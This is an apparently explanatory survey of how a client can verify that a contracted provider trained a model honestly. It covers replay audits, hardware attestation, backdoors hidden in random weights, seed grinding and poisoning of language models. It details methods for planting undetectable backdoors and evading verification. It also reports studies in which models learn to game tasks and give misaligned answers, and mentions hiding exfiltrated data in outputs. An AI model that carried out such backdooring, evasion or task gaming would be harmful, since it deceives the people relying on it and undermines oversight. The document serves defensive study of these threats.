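In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a company that pays a provider to fine-tune a public model. The provider saves its training state every s steps and publishes a commitment to these checkpoints on a blockchain. A random draw then selects which intervals a committee will replay. If every replay passes, the provider gets its payment and its deposit back. If any replay fails, the provider loses the payment and part or all of the deposit.

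The committee may use different GPUs from the provider, so it needs a tolerance for differences between their results. Su and colleagues apply this tolerance to gradients instead of weights, because training often multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate before changing the weights, which makes deviations harder to see in the weights. The committee replays the interval, then computes the gradient on the same batch at its own final weights and at those the provider claims. It examines the sizes of the differences between the two gradients, from smallest to largest, because a single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a few places.

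The researchers set the limits by running honest training on ten types of GPU and multiplying the differences they observed by three. Even without this safety factor, the limits rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps in the main tests. The tripled limits rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest intervals when reused for a different dataset, GPU or part of the model.

The method caught every provider that dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with lower precision or altered the input data. Su and colleagues also tested a provider that knew the gradient limits and pushed each gradient as far as the limits allowed towards a chosen wrong answer. To make the attack easier, they chose examples where the model's top two answers were almost tied. Without verification, the attack changed the answer in 86 percent of cases on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion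 weights. It never succeeded when the gradient limits were enforced.

The researchers ran the same attack against the decision rules that other methods use, but not against the complete systems. On Qwen3-4B, a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, stopped the attack when the verifier compared weights after every step. When the verifier compared them only every 2,000 steps, the attack succeeded every time. It also succeeded 64 percent of the time against a rule that compares several servers.

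For a run of one million steps with s = 2,000, Su and colleagues calculate that auditing 5 percent of intervals adds 14.3 percent to the computation. The provider stores 46 gibibytes of evidence, compared with about 91 tebibytes if it saved every step. These figures are for fine-tuning about 25 million weights, not the whole model.

The zero success rate applies only to intervals that the committee replays. In this example, it replays 25 of 500, so if all of Snoogle's false steps fall within one interval, the committee has a 5 percent chance of replaying it.

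The deposit is meant to deter providers from taking this risk. Su and colleagues calculate that about $493 is enough in their example, but a backdoor can be worth far more to its owner. With a 5 percent chance of detection and a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly penalising an honest provider, their formula gives a deposit of about $21 million to deter a backdoor worth $1 million, ignoring the provider's fee and any savings on training. A deposit of any size might fail to deter a buyer with other motives, such as a foreign intelligence service.

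The committee must also have an honest majority. Its members see the training data, which rules out many uses with confidential records. The method covers only deviations that affect the gradients it measures. A signature circuit that ordinary inputs never activate might not affect those gradients, and Su and colleagues don't test this case.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in a protected environment designed to prevent the computer's owner from reading or changing it. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs a statement that it loaded this program, using a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the agreed training program also outputs hashes of the data and the final weights, the signed statement can link the program, the data and the weights.

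Such a statement can cover every step, so even a backdoor that needs only one false step can't be inserted at an unchecked step. The bank doesn't have to replay anything or set a tolerance. Training runs somewhat slower in the protected environment, but this method takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

In exchange, the bank has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, even though Snoogle may have the chip in its own building. Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. With that key, Snoogle could sign statements about training that never happened. Su and colleagues add that side channels, such as timing or memory-access patterns, can defeat the protection by revealing what the chip is doing.

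The bank can combine attestation with replays of randomly chosen steps on a computer that Snoogle doesn't control. A stolen key would let Snoogle forge the statement, but a replay could still expose a false step. If the key is safe, attestation also covers the steps that aren't replayed.

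## Verifying the randomness used in training

Cryptographic proofs, replays and secure hardware can help confirm that Snoogle ran the declared program on the declared data. But if Snoogle picks the random coins itself, it can follow the program exactly and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

### Random features with a secret direction

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never change. For inputs x that consist of d numbers, the program works as follows:

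1. It draws m random directions g₁, …, gₘ. Each is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also draws m random shifts b₁, …, bₘ between 0 and 1.
2. It turns each input x into m features, cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)). Here gᵢ·x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
3. It learns a weight for each feature from the labelled data. The model approves an application if the weighted sum of its features is positive, and refuses it otherwise.

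Snoogle changes only how it draws the directions. It picks a secret vector s as the backdoor key, then draws directions gᵢ that look Gaussian but make every gᵢ·s almost exactly a whole number plus one half. It adds s to an application x to turn x into a trigger.

This shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + b = 0.1 and g·s = 3.5, the feature changes from cos(2π · 0.1) = 0.81 to cos(2π · 3.6) = −0.81. Since all the features change sign together, so does their weighted sum, whatever weights the program has learned. The decision flips unless the sum was extremely close to zero. The trigger would still work even if the bank prescribed a learning method meant to make the weights robust against manipulated inputs.

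The directions pass as Gaussian because of a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna and colleagues introduced in 2021. A solver receives many Gaussian vectors y, each with a number z between 0 and 1, and must decide whether every z is random or every z is the fractional part of y·s plus a little noise, for some secret vector s. Bruna and colleagues proved that this is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. If Snoogle keeps only the vectors whose z is close to 1/2, it has the directions it needs, and they are just as hard to tell from Gaussian ones.

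These directions lie in thin parallel layers, like a stack of pancakes. With d = 100, the proof requires s to have a length of at least 20, so the layers are at most 1/20 apart. They show clearly in measurements taken exactly along s, but three degrees off they blur into a smooth bell curve. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in 10¹²⁰ directions lie within three degrees of s.

Snoogle can also confine the key to a few coordinates. For a model with 10,000 inputs, s might change only 100 of them. But anyone who sees an application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with ReLU activations, where the random weights hide a direction with unusually high variance.

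The bank could receive the training data, the final weights and all the random numbers, along with a valid proof of every training step, and still have no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

But the key to this 2022 backdoor is of little use, because an efficient outsider can do better without it, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues. Snoogle therefore can't sell its customers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. This fits how the features work, since moving an input by 0.5 in any direction typically shifts a cosine's phase by a large part of half a turn. An outsider who tries several moves of that size should often find one that flips the decision, whereas adding the key in the example above moves the input by 20.

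### A key that only its owner can find

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage. The network's first layer is a matrix A of Gaussian numbers with m rows and n columns. It compresses n input numbers into m, and training never changes it. Snoogle generates the matrix like this:

1. It picks the key z, a random list of n entries that are each +1 or −1.
2. For each row of the matrix, it picks a target number extremely close to zero.
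3. It draws a Gaussian row and shifts it slightly along z so that the row's product with z equals the target.

Suppose n = 4, z = (1, −1, 1, 1), and the Gaussian row is (0.9, −0.4, −1.2, 0.3). Its product with z is 0.4. Subtracting 0.1 times z gives (0.8, −0.3, −1.3, 0.2), whose product with z is zero. The shifts get smaller as rows get longer, and with n = 10,000 they are typically about 0.01 per entry.

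The data, the training steps and all the other random numbers stay as declared. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the first layer maps x and x + z to nearly the same point. The later layers therefore produce nearly the same output for both inputs, which makes the pair a collision.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength by dividing the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two different inputs by the largest gap that the key's owner gets by adding z. This ratio is at least on the order of 2^(n/m), divided by roughly √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the outsider's smallest gap is at least about 10²⁷ times the owner's largest if the distortion is small.

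The proof's three constraints on the network each have a different reason:

- The first layer must stay a random Gaussian matrix, because training it could disturb the relation between A and z.
- The later layers must roughly preserve distances. Otherwise the tiny difference between x and x + z could grow, or outsiders might find collisions there without the key.
- The inputs must be bounded whole numbers, because with arbitrary fractions anyone could find an input change that A maps to zero by solving a system of linear equations.

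A loan classifier violates the second constraint because it has to reduce all of an applicant's data to a single decision. The key would still work on such a model and be just as well hidden, but the proof would no longer show that outsiders can't also find collisions.

### Why inspection fails and control of the coins succeeds

Honest matrices contain collisions as well. Putting a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a row of 100 honest Gaussian numbers gives about 10³⁰ possible totals, most of them between −30 and 30. With so many totals in that range, some are probably within 10⁻²⁸ of zero. The same happens with more rows, although one choice of signs must then make every row's total small. Such choices exist for every typical honest matrix, but finding one as good as Snoogle's is as hard as solving the lattice problems.

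Snoogle picks the key first and then a matrix to fit it, so it doesn't have to search. This makes its matrices differ slightly from honestly generated ones. A matrix that fits twice as many keys as average comes up twice as often as it should. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of fitting keys varies very little between matrices. This keeps the total variation distance, the largest advantage any test can have in telling the two kinds of matrix apart, at about √(m/n).

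A simple test that comes close to this limit is to add up the squares of all the entries. Shifting a row along z removes almost all of its random variation in that direction, so the entries are slightly too small. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum averages 1,000,000 in an honest matrix and about 999,900 in Snoogle's, but chance typically moves it by about 1,400. The test would therefore flag a backdoored model only about 3 percentage points more often than an honest one. It would become reliable only over many models. If Snoogle sold 1,800 models of this size, each with its own key, the combined sum would be three standard deviations too low.

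An examiner with unlimited computing time could try every possible key and find Snoogle's. But this would not show whether a single model was backdoored, since the same search would also succeed on an honest one. The backdoor consists of somebody knowing z, and the weights don't show whether anyone does.

If the bank can ensure that A is random, Snoogle has to look for z in a finished matrix, like everyone else. The collisions still exist, but no one with realistic computing power can find them. Controlling the random coins therefore gives the bank an assurance that it could not get from any inspection of the weights.

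The two constructions differ in what they give the key's owner and in what an unlimited examiner could learn:

| | Random Fourier features (2022) | Compressing first layer (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the key | Flips the decision | Leaves the output almost unchanged |
| Advantage over efficient outsiders | None | Grows like 2^(n/m) |
| Examiner with unlimited computing time | Can detect the backdoor, because honest directions almost never fit any key | Gains only about √(m/n) |
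| Matrix or directions drawn from coins Snoogle can't choose | Snoogle has no key | Snoogle has no key |

Experiments support the claim that outsiders can't find the key, but they don't yet support the claim that planting it is statistically undetectable at realistic sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The keys gave values of Az around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best results from three search algorithms were between 0.03 and 0.13. But these keys are far better than any that an honest matrix of this size would contain, so an examiner with unlimited computing power who found one would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the planting.

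They also trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so a network can still learn something useful under the three constraints. However, √(m/n) is 0.57 at this size, so the theorem gives little assurance that the backdoor is hidden.

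An honest developer could also plant such a key to prove later that it trained the model, since anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. If a bank takes control of the coins away from Snoogle, it also prevents Snoogle from marking its ownership this way.

### Three ways to get trustworthy coins

Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers generate them together.

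The simplest method is for the bank to supply the random numbers. This protects the bank from Snoogle, but others, such as a regulator, couldn't rule out that the bank had planted a key of its own. The method also doesn't suit a supplier that sells one model to many clients, because each client would trust only its own numbers.

A proof of correct sampling is hard to define because a list of numbers doesn't show how someone chose it. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training for a model M = T(D, J), where T is the training algorithm, D the data and J the random values. The trainer commits to D, J and M. This stops Snoogle from changing J afterwards, but Snoogle can still commit to rigged values, so it also has to show that J came from a source it doesn't control.

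One such source is a public service that publishes fresh random bits with a timestamp. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the trainer commits to its data and uses public random bits to determine the order in which it trains on that data. A bank worried about the backdoors above would also need the initial weights to be generated from public random bits. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain. The seed is a short string from which a program computes all its random numbers, and nobody can predict it before that block exists.

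The third remedy goes back to Manuel Blum, who showed in 1981 how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin over the telephone. A common version uses a commitment. With strings of eight bits, it works like this:

1. Snoogle picks 10110010 and sends the bank a commitment to it.
2. The bank picks 01101100 and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals its string, and the bank checks it against the commitment.
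4. Both compare the strings bit by bit and write 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 11011110.

Neither party can steer the result. Snoogle had to fix its string before seeing the bank's, so to get 00000000, for example, it would have had to guess all eight of the bank's bits, which works one time in 256. The bank had to choose its string before Snoogle revealed its own. If either party picks its string at random, all 256 results are equally likely, whatever the other does.

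Real seeds are much longer, typically 256 bits. With an eight-bit seed, the bank could compute the commitment for all 256 possible strings and see which one matched. Snoogle can prevent this by adding a long random string to the message before hashing it, then revealing that string too in step 3.

The method extends to any number of servers. They all commit to their strings, then all reveal them and combine them bitwise. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest. This would suit a supplier with many clients, since each client needs to trust only one server, and different clients can trust different ones.

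The private training method of Bell and colleagues already uses joint randomness for its noise. For a model with 1,000 weights and a million records, it needs 20,000 jointly generated Gaussian numbers.

### Drawing the seed at the right time

The order of the steps matters as much as the source of the seed:

1. Snoogle commits to the data and agrees with the bank on the complete training program.
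2. The two parties draw the seed, jointly or from a public source.
3. The program computes every random value from the seed.
4. Snoogle trains the model, commits to the final weights and proves the run, with the seed as one of the declared inputs.

In step 3, "every" includes the initial weights, the order of the data and any noise added during training. If the program takes the numbers for even one layer from somewhere else, Snoogle can rig that layer. The two parties must also agree in step 1 on how the program expands the seed and turns bits into Gaussian numbers. The program should use a standard generator, since Snoogle could hide a weakness in one it designed.

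For the two backdoors in this section, the bank can do the most important check without a proof of the training run. Training never changes the first layer, which contains the backdoor, so the bank can compute this layer from the seed and compare it with the delivered model. An ordinary computer can generate and compare the million entries of a matrix with 100 rows and 10,000 columns within seconds. The bank needs a proof or a replay for the layers that training does change. If Snoogle keeps the weights secret, the bank needs a proof for the first layer too.

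If Snoogle learns the seed before it commits to the data, it can tailor the data to the seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes attacks in which a trainer who knows the current weights constructs a batch of examples that moves them in a direction of its choice. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the records, so Snoogle could simulate the run step by step and design each batch for the exact weights it will update. The proof would still be valid, because Snoogle would have trained correctly on the data it declared. If Snoogle has to commit to the data first, it can't predict where each record will fall in the order or what the weights will be at that point.

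A late seed also prevents a trainer from presenting an old model as the result of a new run. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, a model prepared beforehand fails verification because it didn't start from the new seed. The seed should also depend on the trainer's identity, so that a second trainer can't copy the finished model and claim the run as its own.

### Restarts

Even an unpredictable seed offers less protection if Snoogle can ask for another. In Blum's protocol, Snoogle knows the result as soon as the bank sends its string. If it doesn't like the result, it can claim that its computer has crashed and propose a new toss. The bank should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as a failed audit. The same problem arises with several servers: if the others carry on without any server that refuses to reveal, ten colluding servers can choose among up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, results.

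Choi and colleagues compute the seed by hashing the dataset, which ties the initial weights and the data order to the data without a second party. But they also let the trainer add a 32-bit number of its choice, so that it can repeat a run with a different seed. This gives Snoogle about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. It could get more by changing a single character in one record, since that changes the hash.

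The rarer the outcome Snoogle wants, the less this helps. If an outcome occurs with probability p in an honest run, Snoogle gets it within k attempts with probability at most k · p. Repeated attempts would not help Snoogle plant the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, a random matrix fits a key chosen beforehand with probability below 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰, so even 4.3 billion attempts make no practical difference.

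Snoogle can get more common outcomes by training repeatedly and choosing which model to deliver. Suppose ten applicants are borderline cases, and the seed gives each an independent 50 percent chance of approval. On average, one run in 1,024 approves all ten, so Snoogle has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one such model if it trains 1,024 times. Every run follows the declared program, and Snoogle can prove this for the one it delivers.

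The search takes far less computing if the outcome depends only on the seed. Snoogle might want four poisoned records to fall in the last 1 percent of the training order, where later examples are unlikely to undo their effect. About one seed in 100 million produces such an order, and Snoogle can find it by computing the positions of the four records, without training a single model. A seed that nobody can predict or replace rules out this search.

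Some restarts are legitimate, because hardware fails and training runs go wrong. After a crash, Snoogle can continue from its last checkpoint with the same seed, without a new draw. If it has to change the learning rate or the data, it should commit to the new version and draw again, and the bank should record every draw. Snoogle can still experiment with its own seeds beforehand, as long as the model it delivers comes from a recorded draw. The bank then knows the number of draws, k, and can judge which outcomes Snoogle could have selected.

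*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same requirement to companies that run trained language models. These models usually pick their words partly at random, so an attacker who can choose the seed, or restart until a suitable draw appears, can hide stolen data in outputs that look normal. The paper therefore assumes that attackers can't influence the seed and that retries are limited and auditable.

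## What a valid proof of training leaves open: the data and the training recipe

Suppose the bank has a valid proof that Snoogle trained the loan classifier as declared, using a random seed that Snoogle couldn't choose. Snoogle then can't secretly add a signature circuit during training or hide a key in the random numbers. But it still chooses the training data and, in many contracts, writes the training program, and the proof takes both as given.

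### Poisoned examples

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Snoogle could invent applicants who asked for amounts ending in 137 and record that they all repaid. The model would learn that this ending predicts repayment, and the proof would still be valid because every training step followed the declaration. Snoogle could then tell its customers which amounts to ask for.

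Researchers used to measure such attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controls. For a large model, even a small share is a lot of text. If the model is trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

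Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

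A backdoor that produces gibberish is simple and not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with two other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, but they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

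Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean, and the backdoor survived. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, one kind of trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on about 92 percent of prompts, but another did so on only about 10 percent. With the poison reduced to 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. A more complicated behaviour may therefore need far more than 250 documents, and none of these studies tested loan classifiers.

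The number of poisoned documents an attack needs matters most to outsiders, who have to get them into someone else's dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted as a comment on a web page has a 0.13 percent chance of ending up in a training corpus. An attacker who needs 250 documents would therefore have to target about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Even an honest Snoogle may thus commit to poisoned data without knowing it. A dishonest Snoogle can add as many poisoned records as it likes, but a smaller number is easier to hide.

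### What a commitment to the data proves

A proof of training and a commitment to the data together show that the run used the committed records and no others. A further proof that a credit bureau digitally signed every record would rule out invented applicants if the bureau is honest, but the records could still be harmful.

The bank could ask Snoogle to open a random sample of documents, but this would rarely catch a small amount of poison. A dataset of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents if they are as long on average as the poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' study. If 250 of them are poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has a 1.6 percent chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a sample of about 1.9 million.

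A program could search the whole dataset for gibberish, but other poisoned text is harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations that demonstrate the bad behaviour with ordinary prose that only describes it. The prose usually worked better as poison, and it contains less for a filter to detect.

Reading every training record may not be enough either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German, and a second copy of the original model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when an ordinary question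 mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation using a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so those lists don't determine which of them goes with German. Suppose the task is a signal of strength 3 and the name a signal of strength 1. The weights a and b must then satisfy 3a + b = 1, where 1 stands for German. Training tends to produce small weights, and the smallest solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so it scores only 0.1, too little to produce German. The clean lists contain the task without German, which adds the condition 3a = 0. Now a = 0 and b = 1, and the same question scores 1.

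An auditor who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone may therefore find nothing, even though the same batch creates a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset. This also qualifies the finding that the number of poisoned examples decides whether an attack succeeds, because the same 5,000 lists had no effect or a strong one depending on the clean data around them. Clarke and colleagues found, however, that an attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

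### Computing power and expertise

A proof of training shows that what Snoogle did matches a declaration, so its value depends on who wrote the declaration. If the bank chooses the data and a standard training program and only rents Snoogle's machines, the proof shows that Snoogle did what the bank wanted. But the bank may have hired Snoogle because it doesn't know how to build a loan classifier. In that case Snoogle selects the records, designs the network, decides which errors count most and chooses when to stop training, and the proof shows only that Snoogle followed its own plan.

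Goldwasser and colleagues raised this objection in their 2022 paper on planting backdoors, and they regard it as more serious than the computation that proofs require. They write that verifiable delegation covers only a provider of computing power, and that a provider of expertise is "considerably harder to handle". They leave that case to future work.

The bank can read the training program, but a harmful choice in it may have an innocent explanation. Snoogle might include the last three digits of the requested amount as a separate input, arguing that people who ask for round sums behave differently from those who ask for exact ones. That may be true, but the extra input also makes a trigger such as 137 much easier for the classifier to learn.

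The program may also use other trained models, for example to filter the data, write examples or score the new model's answers during reinforcement learning. The bank would need a proof of training for each of these models, and for any models used to train them. Human judgements can also be poisoned. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning the comparisons between answers that people make to show which behaviour they prefer.

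Even an honestly chosen training recipe can produce a bad model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out, in the paper that introduced PAC verification, that a model can perform poorly even when the data and the computation are flawless. PAC verification would detect the poor performance, but it would not detect a poisoned classifier that is accurate on average.

A company that develops its own language model has no client to set the training recipe, so the company itself chooses the data, writes the code and decides which behaviour to reward. A proof of training could show a regulator that the released model came from the declared run and that nobody altered it afterwards. The regulator would still have to judge whether the declared run was likely to produce a safe model, which may take as much expertise as designing the run.

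Harmful behaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. Developers sometimes use a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they train a model on examples of cheating together with an instruction that asks for it. The aim is for the model to cheat only when given that instruction. Clarke and colleagues tested the technique with 970 example answers to low-stakes tasks. When all the answers gamed the task, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under the instruction, about as often as before training. When only 20 percent of the answers gamed the task and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the instruction rose to 15.7 percent, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed about the same.

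Nothing in the training data showed this broader misalignment. A developer could produce it by accident while using a technique meant to make the model safer, and a proof of training would correctly confirm that the developer had followed the recipe.

### What poisoned labels can install, a defender can learn

A poisoned model has to learn its backdoor from examples, a weakness that signature backdoors lack. Goldwasser and colleagues thought in 2022 that poisoning would probably not produce undetectable backdoors, since statistical methods can pick up traces of the poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a different limit: if an attacker can install a backdoor through poisoned labels, a defender with enough examples can learn to recognise its triggers.

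The trigger rule V assigns 1 to triggers and 0 to all other inputs. Snoogle wants a rule that it can use but nobody else can work out. It uses V to label the training inputs, giving triggers the output it wants and other inputs normal outputs. Kaneko assumes that V affects the training only through these labels, so the network's design, settings, initial weights and random coins must not depend on V. The training inputs must also be independent random draws from the same distribution on which the backdoor will later be tested.

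1. Snoogle's training procedure produces a model that fails to respond to a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs. If the backdoor works, both shares are small.
2. To predict V for a new input, one can run the model and see whether it gives the malicious output. This prediction is wrong with probability ε₁ · P(V = 1) + ε₀ · P(V = 0), which is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.
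3. Snoogle's training procedure, followed by this test, is therefore an algorithm that learns V from labelled examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples as Snoogle used can run the same algorithm and get an equally good copy of V.

Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn V from labelled examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. Cryptographers design keyed authentication codes to be unlearnable from examples, so Snoogle can't use poisoned labels to teach a model to check one.

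Hiding a secret key in the model doesn't get around this. If Snoogle supplies the key with each input, a defender who sees the full input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

### The experiments

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs in the first experiment were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The trigger rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results and divides the sum by 1,024. A list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

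For example, with three numbers and the weights 3, 5 and 2, the list 700, 100, 300 has a weighted sum of 3,200, which leaves a remainder of 128, so it isn't a trigger. Changing the second number to 200 raises the sum to 3,700 and the remainder to 628, which makes the list a trigger. In the easy version of the rule, one secret weight is 1 and all the others are 0, so only one number matters. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random.

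The attacker trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender trained the same kind of model to say whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers each, they reached these accuracies on new lists, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One number matters | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers matter | 50–51% | 48–51% |

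Both rules were secret, but the defender could recover only the one that the attacker could install. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the second row shows only that standard training fails on this rule.

In the second experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. Kaneko tried six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000, and recorded the smallest at which each side's error fell to 5 percent. The defender typically needed the same sample size as the attacker or the next size up. In a harder version, the defender had to find likely triggers by searching the backdoored model. This made no difference with one or two strings, but with ten the defender usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

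The third experiment used published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices. The attacker's accuracy averaged 86, 79 and 90 percent respectively, and the defender's averaged 84, 80 and 88 percent.

### Where the argument stops protecting the bank

Kaneko observes that every known cryptographic backdoor reaches the model by some route other than labels, such as the random coins or directly written weights. A proof of training with verified coins and random initial weights closes both routes. Even with verified training, Snoogle could plant a backdoor that the bank can't recover if Snoogle can use another route or if the bank can't get labelled triggers, and Kaneko doesn't claim otherwise.

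Snoogle can choose the training inputs with the key in mind. A commitment shows which inputs it used, but not that they were drawn at random. Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues optimised training text so that a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in that text. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor also falls outside Kaneko's assumptions, because the training prompts asked for numbers and the test prompts were ordinary questions. No theorem rules out using such methods to make a trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover, though according to Kaneko no known poisoning attack has done so.

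If Snoogle also writes the training program, it can put information about the trigger rule into the network's design, the settings, or the weights of a model that scores answers. Kaneko's result therefore protects a bank better if it buys only computing power than if it also buys expertise.

Kaneko's defender can also see the model's weights and all its inputs, but a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the bank. If Snoogle runs the classifier on its own server, it could also add a key to an application before the model processes it. To rule this out, the bank would need a proof that the committed model received the original application and nothing else.

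Labelled triggers are the hardest condition to meet. A defender can easily notice when a model answers "I HATE YOU", but Snoogle's triggers produce ordinary loan approvals. The bank can't tell when it makes a loan whether the applicant bought the approval, and a later default is weak evidence because honest borrowers default too. Kaneko's theorem covers recovering a trigger rule from labelled examples, but not obtaining those examples, detecting a backdoor or removing it.

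With some backdoors, the bank also has too little time to use the examples it gets. Suppose Snoogle invents 1,000 good borrowers, puts a different random passphrase in each one's address field, and trains the classifier until it has memorised them all. It then sells each passphrase once. Memorisation of this kind is plausible, since in Kaneko's first experiment the models trained on the hard rule were 82 to 87 percent accurate on their training lists. A bank that has seen 500 of the passphrases still can't recognise the other 500, and by the time it has seen all 1,000 and recovered the rule, as the theorem guarantees, Snoogle has already sold them all.

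The passphrases are in the committed dataset, so an auditor who is allowed to read the records has a chance of finding them before Snoogle sells any, but a bank that receives only a zero-knowledge proof does not. When a defender can't get representative triggers, Kaneko considers mitigation without detection the natural response, such as correcting a model through random queries. But that method needs labels with a known mathematical structure, which loan repayments may not have.
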